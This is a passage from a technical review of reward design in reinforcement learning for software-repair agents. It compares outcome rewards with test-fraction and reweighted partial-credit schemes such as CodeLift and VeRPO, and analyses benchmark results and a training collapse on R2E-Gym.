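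| Stage of training | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) | Tasks with no success in ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4 | 31.0 | 69.0 |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5 | 43.0 | 57.0 |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| After the second stage, with a longer context | 39.0 | 58.4 | 41.6 |

The last column is 100 minus pass@10. If every task had the same 20.5% chance of success, only about 10% of tasks would fail all ten attempts, but the actual share was 57%. On most tasks, an outcome reward would therefore have had no success to reinforce in a group of ten. Reinforcement learning still reduced that share by about 15 points. Some of those tasks probably had a low but nonzero success rate from the start, since a task with a 3% chance of success fails ten times in a row 74% of the time. Others may have become solvable because the model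 learned general skills from easier tasks, as it did in the experiments with added easy examples.

The run does not test what happens on tasks that stay unsolved, because the researchers removed every training task the model had never solved before the second stage began, judging these tasks probably unsolvable. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward for attempts that ran past a set number of turns, so the reward was not purely pass-or-fail. Two failed attempts could receive different rewards, but the difference reflected their length, not their progress.

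*DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of Together AI and the Agentica team, skipped the fine-tuning step. It trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of executable repair tasks, with the outcome reward and a five-minute limit on the tests. In 200 steps, pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. With two other collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, many groups contained no success and the model improved little. The developers credit R2E-Gym's good spread of difficulty, which let the agent move on to harder problems as it got better. The results on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith are about as close as the published record comes to showing an outcome reward fail on repair tasks for lack of successes, but Together AI did not report a run with partial credit on either collection.

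Much smaller models now start where these runs did. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on R2E-Gym with a GRPO baseline that scores patches as pass or fail, and raised its first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.9% to 38.9%. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), training on correctness alone raised an agent's score on 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks from 35.2% to 39.6%, and its pass@8 from 51.1% to 56.7%. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports 32.1% for Qwen3-14B after 400 steps with test outcomes as the only reward.

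All three also report gaining roughly another three points from an addition to the basic recipe. The first added a second attempt after each failure, the second a reward related to verification, and the third a reward for the agent's behavior. So the outcome reward leaves room for improvement even from a good start, but gains of this size are little evidence of whether credit for unfinished repairs would provide that improvement.

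### Why the signal is strongest near 50%

If an agent solves a task with probability p, the outcome reward has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.05 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, and vanishes at 0 and 1. It appears directly in the update. Let g₊ be the average of ∇ log π over successful attempts, that is, the direction in which the parameters should move to make those attempts more likely, and let g₋ be the same average over failed attempts. The gradient of the success rate is the average of r∇ log π, where r is the reward, so

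∇p = p g₊

Averaged over all attempts, ∇ log π is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. That gives p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0, and substituting for g₊ leads to

∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

The update is the product of the reward's variance and the difference between successful and failed attempts. If that difference were the same at every success rate, a task the model solves 50% of the time would produce an update about five times as large as a task it solves 5% of the time, and 25 times as large as one it solves 1% of the time.

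*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) uses other arguments to reach the same optimum, a 50% pass rate. A group of N attempts with k successes contains k(N − k) pairs of one success and one failure. With eight attempts, that is 16 pairs when four succeed and seven when one does. The average squared advantage under RLOO is k(N − k)/(N − 1)², which also peaks when half the attempts succeed. A task with a 50% pass rate is also the least likely to produce a zero-signal group, in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

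GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes part of this effect by rescaling the advantages so that their average square is 1 in every group with mixed outcomes, whether one attempt succeeded or four. Under GRPO, a success rate near one half helps mainly by making a group more likely to have mixed outcomes, which it needs to be usable. Zhu and colleagues trained without this division, so their full argument applies to their own training.

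A strong signal is not always valuable, because the formula's second factor, g₊ − g₋, can differ greatly between tasks. An agent may learn more from a single success on a problem it almost never solves than from four successes on one it has half mastered. Zhu and colleagues therefore present 50% as the point where reward contrast within a group is greatest, and do not claim that developers should keep every task there.

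Partial credit avoids the factor p(1 − p), but its update raises the expected partial score, not necessarily p. It raised p enough for the model to start learning from the outcome reward in the HAS puzzles, but not in PREPEND.

### Changing the attempts and keeping the reward

If an outcome reward works best when about half the attempts succeed, a trainer can try to make the attempts easier or harder to get closer to that rate. Zhu and colleagues do this with Prefix Sampling, which starts new attempts from partway through earlier ones.

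1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. The trainer discards the group if all eight succeed or all eight fail.
2. If one or two attempts succeeded, the trainer saves the first part of a successful attempt. If six or seven succeeded, it saves the first part of a failed one.
3. It rebuilds the state of the repository by running the saved commands again. The current model then makes eight new attempts from that point, with a head start on hard tasks and a handicap on easy ones.
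4. Only the newly written text counts in the update, so the model gets no credit or blame for the replayed part.
5. The trainer lengthens or shortens the saved part over time to keep the success rate of the new attempts close to 50%.

The researchers tested this on two Qwen3 models, trained on R2E-Gym and evaluated on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Best score, ordinary attempts | Best score, Prefix Sampling | Hours to reach the ordinary run's best level | Hours with Prefix Sampling |
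|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 27.4% | 29.5% | 133.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.6% | 42.2% | 268.0 | 172.9 |

The larger model learned faster with partial credit, but its final advantage is less clear. The paper highlights a lead of 5.4 points at step 290, and ordinary training made up that difference by step 410. The smaller model did end about two points higher than with ordinary training, but each arm was trained only once, and the repeated evaluations measure only the noise in testing. Variation between training recipes can easily exceed two points. For example, Qwen3-14B trained on R2E-Gym tasks with an outcome reward scored 27.4% here and 32.1% in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*.

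Prefix Sampling also doesn't help with a task the model fails all eight times, because it has no successful attempt to restart from. Much of its benefit may come from easy problems. In an ablation on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, training converged at step 211 without Prefix Sampling, at step 186 with head starts on hard problems alone, and at step 110 with handicaps on easy problems as well.

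Outside help can let an agent solve tasks it never solves alone. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct retry failed code repairs with hints from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude received the reference patch and the error output, and suggested a plan, a correction and the place to edit. Hints raised the share of successful attempts from 16.9% to 20.3% across 817 training tasks. The researchers then paired successful and failed attempts at the same task and trained the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. The agent received no hints at test time.

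The trained agent solved 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 9.4% for the original model. A version trained without the hinted attempts reached 19.8%, so hints account for at most 2.6 of the 13 points gained. Those 2.6 points are 13 of the 500 tasks, and the paper gives an uncertainty of ±3.6 points for the final score. At pass@32 the gap was wider, 38.4% with hinted attempts and 34.2% without. The training data also included attempts by Claude, so some of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. When Da and colleagues used hinted attempts for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the score fell from 20.8% to 16.8%, probably because the model came to rely on having a hint in the prompt.

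After a failed patch, FC-SWE resets the repository and gives the agent another attempt, with the failed patch and the test output in its context. Each attempt keeps its own reward of 0 or 1, so a later success does not raise the reward for the earlier failure. All attempts at a task form one comparison group, so even when the first eight fail, the eight retries can still provide a success. Liufu and colleagues report a first-attempt score of 41.7%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary GRPO. However, the retries require more computation. If 30% of first attempts succeed, a group of eight grows to an average of 13.6 attempts, and the researchers did not give the GRPO arm the same number.

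### No comparison with partial credit at equal compute

The main results for Prefix Sampling, hints and retries all use outcome-reward training as the baseline. None includes a comparison run that rewards unfinished work, so they can't show whether changing the attempts works better than changing the reward. The graph-search study by Prakash and Buvanesh is the closest to a direct comparison. It tested denser rewards and easier training data on the same task, and the easier data worked better. In DELTA, a warm-up and a curriculum both succeed on HAS, but the curriculum used additional puzzles and an extra stage of training.

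An equal-compute comparison for agents would have to count all the compute each method uses, including Claude's work on the hints, the replayed commands, the retries and the warm-up steps. Prefix Sampling does well on this measure, since its timings cover the whole training process and it skips generating the replayed text. A test fraction adds almost no compute, so it could be worth using even if it helped less per attempt.

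The methods might also work better together. With ordinary attempts, an average of only 26 of the 64 groups in each batch gave the 14-billion-parameter agent any signal, and Prefix Sampling raised this to 37. Partial credit might recover some of the remaining groups, where every attempt failed but the test results differed. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many such groups there were.

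## Opposite results for test fractions in repository repair

Two experiments each compared the test fraction with the outcome reward for training repair agents. In the first, the agent improved only with the test fraction. In the second, the outcome reward worked well, while the test fraction left the agent worse than before training.

### From 4% to 22% on SWE-Gym

The favorable result comes from a study published in October 2025 that deals mostly with text games. In the software experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on tasks from SWE-Gym. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* introduced this collection of 2,438 Python tasks, each with unit tests and a working environment. The model solved 4% of the test tasks before training, 4.2% after training on the outcome reward, and 22% after training on the test fraction. Rewards from language models that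 wrote their own tests gave results in between. The researchers conclude that complex tasks require fine-grained test rewards. That conclusion is too strong, because several of the agents in the last section improved a great deal on outcome rewards alone.

The experiment was also small. The appendices describe a training set of 90 tasks, 18 from each of five projects (moto, pydantic, mypy, pandas and DVC). The model made four attempts at each task in each of 15 passes, 5,400 in total, and the researchers then tested it on 25 held-out tasks. The appendices list these settings for a related experiment on the variety of training tasks. That experiment's five-project run is probably the test-fraction run, since the two have the same starting and final scores.

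On 25 tasks, 4.2% is about one success and 22% is five or six. If each agent had made one attempt per task, two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large 10% to 20% of the time. Neither score is a whole number of tasks out of 25, so both may be averages over repeated attempts. Averaging would reduce the noise from sampling but not from the choice of tasks. The appendices mention no repeated training runs. The choice of training tasks also mattered a lot. An agent trained on 90 moto tasks reached only 11% on the mix of all five projects.

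The flat result for the outcome reward is less surprising. If every task had a 4% chance of success, 85% of groups of four attempts would contain no successes. The 5,400 attempts would still have included about 216 successes at that rate, so the model had something to learn from, though perhaps on only a few tasks. Together AI had also seen little improvement on SWE-Gym with an outcome reward.

Other small training runs have had mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a failed attempt to train an agent on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. NovaSky's *SkyRL v0* raised the score of Qwen3-8B, the same model as in the SWE-Gym experiment, from 3.6% to 9.4% on SWE-bench Verified with about 300 training tasks. If NovaSky used an outcome reward, a model that starts near 4% can still learn from one. The appendices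 for the SWE-Gym experiment don't mention the kind of preliminary fine-tuning that Golubev and colleagues used.

### A collapse within 50 steps on R2E-Gym

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison as a baseline for their own reward, CodeLift, which regroups and reweights the tests. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, on 4,455 tasks from R2E-Gym. Each training step used 64 tasks with eight attempts per task. Apart from how they calculated rewards and assigned credit, all the runs used the same settings, including the data, random seed and learning rate.

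The untrained model solved 26.0% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt. After 200 steps with the outcome reward, it solved 34.6%, and its pass@8 rose from 50.6% to 56.8%. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks from the same collection, R2E-Gym, also improved a model with a similar starting score, raising Qwen3-32B from 24.4% to 39.4%.

Xu and colleagues stopped the run with the raw test fraction before it reached step 200. They had decided before the experiments to stop any run whose validation score stayed below its level before training for 30 consecutive steps. They checked the score every ten steps and last checked this run at step 50, so the agent must have been below its starting level since about step 20. Li and colleagues saw an early lead from test fractions that faded, but here the agent lost some of the ability it started with.

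### How the test fraction can favor doing nothing

Xu and colleagues blame the three features of test suites described earlier, and a pandas issue shows the effect of having several tests for one behavior. The issue required that three internal classes give a deprecation warning, that they be removed from a public namespace, and that a function for building data blocks still work. The hidden tests check the warning three times, once per class, but check the namespace and the function only once each. Four other tests pass with every patch. A patch that only adds the warnings passes seven of the nine tests, while a patch that gets only the other two behaviors right passes six, so the second patch scores lower even though it meets more of the requirements.

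When old tests far outnumber new ones, a correct repair barely raises the score. For one issue in the web library aiohttp, the original code already passes 65 of the 66 tests, so an agent that changes nothing scores 0.985 and a perfect repair can add only 0.015. A surplus of easy tests has much the same effect. Most tests in R2E-Gym pass on nearly every patch the agent writes, so an agent can score well while failing every hard test.

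Suppose a task has 98 pass-to-pass tests and two fail-to-pass tests, and a training group consists of four attempts. Three attempts leave the code unchanged, so each passes all the pass-to-pass tests and fails both fail-to-pass tests, for a test fraction of 0.98. The fourth gets one of the fail-to-pass tests to pass but breaks three pass-to-pass tests, so it passes 96 tests and scores 0.96.

The mean is 0.975. The unchanged patches are 0.005 above it and the partial repair is 0.015 below it. The standard deviation is

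σ = √((3 × 0.005² + 0.015²) / 4) ≈ 0.00866

GRPO therefore gives each unchanged patch an advantage of 0.005/0.00866 ≈ +0.58, and gives the partial repair −0.015/0.00866 ≈ −1.73. The update raises the probability of the three unchanged patches and lowers the probability of the only attempt that fixed anything. With the outcome reward, all four attempts would score 0, so the model would not change.

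Xu and colleagues used RLOO, which preserves the size of the gaps between scores. The next table compares the two methods when the fourth patch is better or worse than in the example. In every row, the other three patches leave the code unchanged and score 0.98, and each gets a third of the fourth patch's advantage, with the opposite sign.

| Fourth patch | Test fraction | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
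|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes both target tests and breaks nothing | 1.00 | +1.73 | +0.02 |
| Fixes one target test and breaks three old tests | 0.96 | −1.73 | −0.02 |
| Breaks an import, so every test fails | 0.00 | −1.73 | −0.98 |

With RLOO, a perfect repair gets an advantage of only +0.02, compared with +1 under the outcome reward. A patch that breaks an import gets −0.98, and each unchanged patch in the same group gets +0.33, about sixteen times what the perfect repair got in a separate group. On a test suite like this one, the agent learns mainly to avoid breaking things, which it can do most reliably by leaving the code alone.

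*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports a similar problem in software agents rewarded for single steps, particularly when those rewards are much easier to earn than the outcome reward. Pass-to-pass tests are an extreme case, since they all pass before the agent does any work.

### What the measurements show

Xu and colleagues measured the imbalance on real tasks by comparing each patch with the original repository. They treated all variants of a parameterized test (one that runs the same check on different inputs) as one unit, and counted how many units each patch gained or lost. On average, a patch with a net loss lowered the test fraction 3.71 times as much as a patch with a net gain raised it. When a patch gained exactly one unit and its score went up, the increase was below 0.05 in 65.9% of cases.

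Both calculations used patches from the agent trained with CodeLift, not from the agent that collapsed, so the 3.71 ratio describes the test suites better than the failed run. The ratio may also be partly justified, because bad edits often break many things at once, and a patch that breaks twenty functions should lose more than a patch that repairs one function gains.

The second measurement does come from the failed run. In steps 49 to 51, patches that left the test fraction at its original value received 58.3% of the total positive advantage. In the same steps of the CodeLift run, patches that raised the test fraction received 81.6% of that run's total. These figures fit the explanation that the agent had learned to be too cautious. However, by step 49 the agent had been below its starting level for about 30 steps, so the 58.3% could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause. The 58.3%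 also includes patches that edited the code without any net effect on the tests. A count of empty patches from the first 20 steps would be better evidence.

### Which of the three imbalances did the damage

Two other baselines help to separate the causes. One scores a patch by the harmonic mean of its two pass rates. If f is the share of fail-to-pass tests passed and p is the share of pass-to-pass tests passed, the reward is

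R = 2fp / (f + p)

An unchanged repository has f = 0, so it scores 0 however many old tests it passes. In the example above, the partial repair has f = 1/2 and p = 95/98, so it scores 0.66. The ranking reverses, and GRPO now gives the partial repair +1.73 and each unchanged patch −0.58. The run with this reward did not collapse and ended at 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as with the outcome reward.

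The other baseline, which also collapsed during training, reduces the influence of easy tests by giving the hardest tests in each suite three times the weight of the easiest. The weights are fixed before training. If the two fail-to-pass tests in the example have weight 3 and the 98 others have weight 1, unchanged code still earns 98 of 104 possible points, or 0.94. The partial repair also earns 98 points (95 + 3). If it broke one more old test, four in total, it would score lower than unchanged code.

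The comparison suggests that the imbalance between old and new tests was the main cause. It also shows that partial credit need not ruin training on these tasks, since the harmonic mean gives partial credit too. It provides less evidence about the other two imbalances. No run corrected only for having several tests cover one function, and a weighting much steeper than three to one might have prevented the collapse. The harmonic mean also widens the gaps between scores, which matters under RLOO, so better balance may not be the only reason it worked.

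Xu and colleagues trained each version once, and a single run can fail for reasons unrelated to its reward. But the pattern across runs makes chance a less likely explanation. Of the eight runs with this model, including ablations and other variants, only two collapsed, and those were the two in which unchanged code keeps most of the maximum score. If two of the eight runs had collapsed at random, the probability of it being this pair would be 1 in 28. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because the runs were grouped after the results were seen.

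### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in nearly every respect other than the reward.

| | SWE-Gym experiment | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| Training tasks | 90 | 4,455 |
| Attempts per group | 4 | 8 |
| Advantage method | GRPO | RLOO |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Small | None |
| Attempts with the test fraction | 5,400 | 25,600 by step 50 |
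| Test tasks | 25 from SWE-Gym | 500 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Score before training | 4% | 26.0% |
| Score with the outcome reward | 4.2% | 34.6% |
| Score with the test fraction | 22% | Below the starting level when stopped |

The difference in starting success explains half of the conflict well. With an average success rate of 4%, at most about 15% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure. In the R2E-Gym run with the outcome reward, an average of 47.9% of groups had nonzero advantages, so a much larger share of groups provided a training signal. But starting success does not directly explain why the test fraction helped one agent and harmed the other.

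Learning to keep the old tests passing may indirectly help a weak agent produce a working repair, because such an agent often submits code that doesn't run. A stronger agent breaks working code less often, so it would have less to gain. Neither experiment tested this, and because the weaker agent is also the smaller model, the data cannot separate the effect of starting success from that of the model.

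The training algorithm may also have contributed. When a perfect repair competes with three unchanged patches, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and RLOO gives it +0.02, so GRPO would have preserved much more of the incentive to finish a task. Xu and colleagues found little difference between the two methods using another model and other training tasks, but they compared them on the outcome reward and CodeLift, not on the raw test fraction, where the table above suggests the choice matters most. GRPO would not solve the problem, though, because it severely penalizes the partial repair. The SWE-Gym run also had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have slowed any decline.

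The SWE-Gym run may have ended too early to collapse. Its 5,400 attempts correspond to fewer than 11 of Xu and colleagues' steps, and their agent fell below its starting level at around step 20. But the SWE-Gym run was longer in terms of passes through its tasks. It made 15, while the R2E-Gym run stopped before completing one. The SWE-Gym appendices give only the score after the last pass, so they don't show whether the agent was still improving.

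The most important unknown is which tests the SWE-Gym experiment counted. The researchers describe the reward as the percentage of unit tests passed, without distinguishing pass-to-pass from fail-to-pass tests. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of a training library, describes a grader that runs both kinds on SWE-Gym tasks. If the 2025 experiment did the same, its agent improved despite the incentive to do nothing. If it counted only fail-to-pass tests, an unchanged repository would score 0, the partial repair in the example would score 0.5, and GRPO would reward the repair with +1.73. The two experiments' rewards would then rank the same patches in opposite order despite sharing a name. Training Qwen3-8B on the same 90 tasks with and without the pass-to-pass tests in the fraction would show how much of the disagreement the choice of tests explains.

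## Reweighted tests, snapshots and fault location as partial credit for code repair

Balancing old tests against new ones prevented the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw with the raw fraction of tests passed, but the agent did no better than with the outcome reward. Several recent methods try to get more training signal from unfinished repairs. CodeLift recalculates the weight of every test during training and scores the repository partway through an attempt. Other methods give the agent credit for writing a patch that resembles the reference patch or for finding the code that needs to change.

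### How CodeLift weights the tests

CodeLift computes the test weights from the results of the patches in a rollout group. The trainer already collects these results, so CodeLift doesn't need labels describing what each test checks.

1. Run every hidden test on every final patch.
2. Put tests with identical results across all the patches into one test group.
3. Put patches with identical results on all the tests into one patch group.
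4. For each test group g, compute d_g, the share of patch groups that fail it.
5. Divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1: w_g = d_g / Σ d_h, where the sum runs over all test groups.
6. Score each patch by adding up the weights of the test groups it passes.

Tests that every patch passes get a weight of 0. If at least one patch fails something, a complete repair scores 1.

In the pandas issue from the last section, CodeLift treats the three warning tests as one group with a weight of 0.375. The namespace test also gets 0.375, and the test for building data blocks gets 0.25. The patch that only adds the warnings now scores 0.375, and the patch that gets the other two behaviors right scores 0.625, so the ranking reverses.

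The earlier example with 98 old tests and two target tests has two patch groups, the unchanged code and the partial repair, and four test groups:

| Test group | Share of patch groups that fail it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95 old tests that every patch passes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 old tests that the partial repair breaks | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The target test that the partial repair fixes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The target test that no patch fixes | 1 | 1/2 |

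The unchanged code and the partial repair both score 0.25. All four advantages are zero, so training no longer penalizes the attempt that fixed something, but doesn't reward it either. If the partial repair breaks nothing, the weights become 1/3 for the fixed test and 2/3 for the unfixed one, so the repair scores 1/3 and the unchanged code scores 0.

The next table gives the fourth patch's RLOO advantage under both rewards when the other three patches leave the code unchanged.

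| Fourth patch | Advantage from test fraction | Advantage from CodeLift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes both target tests, breaks nothing | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Fixes one target test, breaks nothing | +0.01 | +0.33 |
| Fixes one target test, breaks three old tests | −0.02 | 0 |
| Breaks an import, so every test fails | −0.98 | −0.33 |

Each unchanged patch still gets an advantage of +0.11 when grouped with the broken import, but this is now much smaller than the +1.00 for a perfect repair. On real patches from training, the average penalty for a net loss of working behavior was 1.08 times the average reward for a net gain, down from 3.71 times with the test fraction.

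The weights also change as the agent improves. A test's weight falls to zero once every patch passes it and returns if a later patch fails it, so a patch has no fixed score. The unchanged code in these examples scores 0, 1/4 or 1/3, depending on what the fourth patch does. The patches also limit how finely tests can be grouped. Two distinct patches allow at most four groups, so tests for unrelated behaviors may share a weight.

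### Scores partway through an attempt

An agent sometimes repairs a bug and then breaks the code again before it stops. If the reward depends only on the final patch, the useful edits get the same advantage as the harmful ones. CodeLift therefore saves a snapshot of the edits whenever the agent runs its own tests with a command such as pytest. The grader runs the hidden tests on each snapshot and scores it with the test weights from the final patches. The output of the agent's own tests has no effect on the reward.

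The trainer divides the attempt into slices at the points where the hidden-test results changed. Under RLOO, the text in slice i of attempt j gets the advantage

Aᵢ = S(sᵢ) − bⱼ

where S(sᵢ) is the score of the repository at the end of the slice and bⱼ is the average final score of the other attempts at the task.

In one attempt at a NumPy issue, the agent changed a regular expression to accept version numbers such as 10.0.1, and all eight tests passed. It then rewrote the whole expression, and five of the tests failed. The final patch scored 1/3, while the other attempts averaged 6/7. Scoring only the final patch would give everything the agent wrote an advantage of −0.52. With snapshots, the work up to the successful repair gets +0.14, and only the later rewrite gets −0.52.

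The method can also penalize correct work. In an attempt at an aiohttp issue, the agent added a version check but forgot to import a name that the check used. At that point 63 of 66 tests passed, fewer than with the original code, and the snapshot scored 0. The agent then added the import and passed every test. The first slice gets an advantage of −0.86, which also penalizes the version check, even though the check is part of the correct final patch.

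Snapshots require extra test runs. In the main experiment, the grader evaluated an average of 2.35 additional patches per attempt. These runs use ordinary processors, and the model generates no extra text.

### Results on two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues compared the rewards after 200 steps of the R2E-Gym training described in the last section. They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified and on the 266 Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, which more often require changes to several files. One baseline is VeRPO, a way of weighting tests that Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Binary*, 2026) designed for programming-contest problems. Another baseline adds snapshots to the harmonic mean. All scores are percentages.

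| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.00 | 43.52 | 12.17 | 27.00 |
| Outcome reward | 34.63 | 50.36 | 16.54 | 34.16 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 51.62 | 16.92 | 32.56 |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.55 | 51.60 | 19.36 | 35.79 |
| Adapted VeRPO | 34.45 | 49.43 | 19.50 | 36.62 |
| CodeLift without snapshots | 35.83 | 51.37 | 19.88 | 36.69 |
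| CodeLift | 38.30 | 55.84 | 20.16 | 36.84 |

CodeLift has the best score in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it leads the outcome reward by 3.67 points at pass@1 and by 6.00 points at pass@8 (62.8% against 56.8%), so the agent trained with partial credit solved more issues at least once. In single-program coding, by contrast, rewarding the fraction of tests passed slightly narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

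On SWE-bench Pro, CodeLift's lead over the other elaborate rewards is small. It beats the adapted VeRPO by 0.66 points at pass@1, or fewer than two issues out of 266. Four different forms of partial credit scored between 19.36% and 20.16%, roughly three points above the outcome reward, so the results support partial credit in general more strongly than they support CodeLift.

Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.10 to 5.28 points for CodeLift's lead over the outcome reward on SWE-bench Verified, calculated by resampling the test issues. They trained only once with each reward, so the interval does not account for variation between training runs. The monitoring scores suggest that this variation matters. After step 180, the outcome-reward agent's score moved between 30.4% and 35.0%, a range wider than the final gap, while CodeLift's stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%. The researchers had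 chosen step 200 as the point of comparison in advance, so they did not pick a favorable moment.

They also trained a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for 100 steps on 1,100 tasks from another collection, SWE-rebench. With RLOO, pass@4 on SWE-bench Verified was 65.40% for CodeLift and 63.20% for the outcome reward. With GRPO, the scores were 65.80% and 61.36%. On SWE-bench Pro, the untrained model solved 34.59% of issues at the first attempt (pass@1). The outcome reward left this almost unchanged, at 34.30% with RLOO and 34.77% with GRPO, while CodeLift raised it to 35.95% and 35.76%. CodeLift scored higher than the outcome reward in every comparison, though its pass@1 lead on SWE-bench Pro amounts to only three or four issues.

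### Weights or snapshots

Removing the snapshots lowers CodeLift's pass@1 by 2.47 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.28 points on SWE-bench Pro. Replacing the weighted score with the outcome reward lowers it by another 1.20 and 3.34 points, respectively. The paper concludes that snapshots matter more on SWE-bench Verified and the weights more on SWE-bench Pro.

The harmonic-mean runs do not fit that conclusion, because adding snapshots to them raised scores more on SWE-bench Pro (2.44 points) than on SWE-bench Verified (1.10 points). The effect of snapshots may depend on the scoring rule, but the pattern could also come from variation between single training runs.

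Another reason to doubt the size of the snapshot effect is that snapshots may have changed the credit for very few attempts. In an analysis of 210 training batches, Xu and colleagues counted 1,047 intermediate slices in the CodeLift run. With 64 tasks per batch and eight attempts per task, 210 batches contain about 107,500 attempts. If the count covers all of them, snapshots changed the credit in at most about one attempt in a hundred. In 23.4% of the slices, a zero or negative advantage became positive, and in 23.9% a positive one became negative. So few changes could still matter if they fell on especially informative attempts, but 2.47 points is a large gain to explain this way. Repeated runs with and without snapshots would settle the question.

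### More groups with a signal

On average, 75.1% of rollout groups had nonzero advantages in the CodeLift run, compared with 47.9% in the outcome-reward run. The agents in the two runs wrote different patches, so the researchers also applied each reward rule to the same patches from the CodeLift run. The outcome reward produced nonzero advantages in 48.07% of the groups, CodeLift without snapshots in 74.99%, and the full method in 75.02%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the test weights.

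In the comparison on identical patches, CodeLift can add a signal only in groups where every patch failed but the partial scores differ. These groups must therefore account for the whole difference of about 27 percentage points. Partial credit made roughly half of the zero-signal groups usable on these tasks.

A developer can also reduce waste by choosing tasks more carefully. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Xiaomi, kept the outcome reward and discarded tasks on which a screening model always succeeded or always failed. The agent then trained on the remaining 5,545 tasks, with 32 attempts at each. With that many attempts, even a task with a 5% success rate has an 81% chance of producing at least one success. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks, rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. The study included no run with partial credit, so it shows only that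 an outcome reward can still improve a strong agent when the tasks are suitable. The filter also removed the tasks that the screening model always failed, which is where partial credit could add the most.

### VeRPO on contest problems and in repair

VeRPO addresses the surplus of easy tests. Before training, Wang and colleagues found that for 53% of the problems in the TACO collection, over 90% of the tests were already easy, meaning that more than 80% of the model's programs passed them. Giving each hard test a larger weight may not be enough when a hundred easy tests outvote ten hard ones. VeRPO therefore also divides each weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

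wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / N(ρⱼ)

Here ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass test j, and α, which the researchers set to 2, controls how strongly the weights favor hard tests. N(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the tests with pass rates close to ρⱼ.

One of the paper's examples has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 and ten hard tests with a pass rate of 0.20. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. If the tests are weighted only by the difficulty factor exp(−αρⱼ), A scores 13.5 and B scores 10.85. Dividing each weight by the number of tests in its group gives each easy test a weight of 0.0015 and each hard test 0.067, so A scores 0.135 and B scores 0.41.

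VeRPO also keeps an outcome reward and adds the two advantages. If the model gets several tries at a program, the outcome reward shrinks by 5% per try, which favors solving the problem in fewer tries.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems. When the model wrote one program per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with the outcome reward by an average of 1.26 points over six benchmark scores. When the model had up to four tries and could revise its program after seeing the test results, the average lead was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces contest problems, where pass@1 was 40.44% with VeRPO and 31.61% with the outcome reward. The share of zero-signal groups was usually 60% to 70% with the outcome reward and below 25% with VeRPO.

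Partial credit explains only part of VeRPO's 8.83-point gain over GRPO on Codeforces. Without its partial reward, VeRPO scored 34.68%, about three points above the GRPO baseline, although both learned only from full successes. That difference must come from other parts of VeRPO or from chance, which leaves 5.76 points for the partial reward.

The ablations also support the earlier evidence against using raw test fractions. A model trained on the test fraction alone scored 29.41% on Codeforces, lower than one trained on the outcome reward. Training with VeRPO's weighted tests alone raised the score to 37.62%. Li and colleagues had found no benefit from giving hard tests more weight in single-program coding, but they fixed the weights before training and did not add an outcome reward. VeRPO recalculates its weights for every group, so a test counts for less once the model has learned to pass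 it.

For repository repair, Xu and colleagues calculated pass rates from both final patches and snapshots taken when the agent tested its work. The adapted VeRPO avoided the collapse but ended at 34.45% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the outcome reward. Its pass@8 was also lower, at 55.4% compared with 56.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, however, it beat the outcome reward by almost three points.

The adaptation may have put VeRPO at a disadvantage. The 5% reduction originally applied to each new program, but in the repair version it applies to each recorded state of the repository. A successful agent that never runs tests therefore gets 0.95, while one that runs them three times gets about 0.81. This discourages testing, which is usually good practice for a repair agent. The researchers also kept the original settings instead of tuning them for repair.

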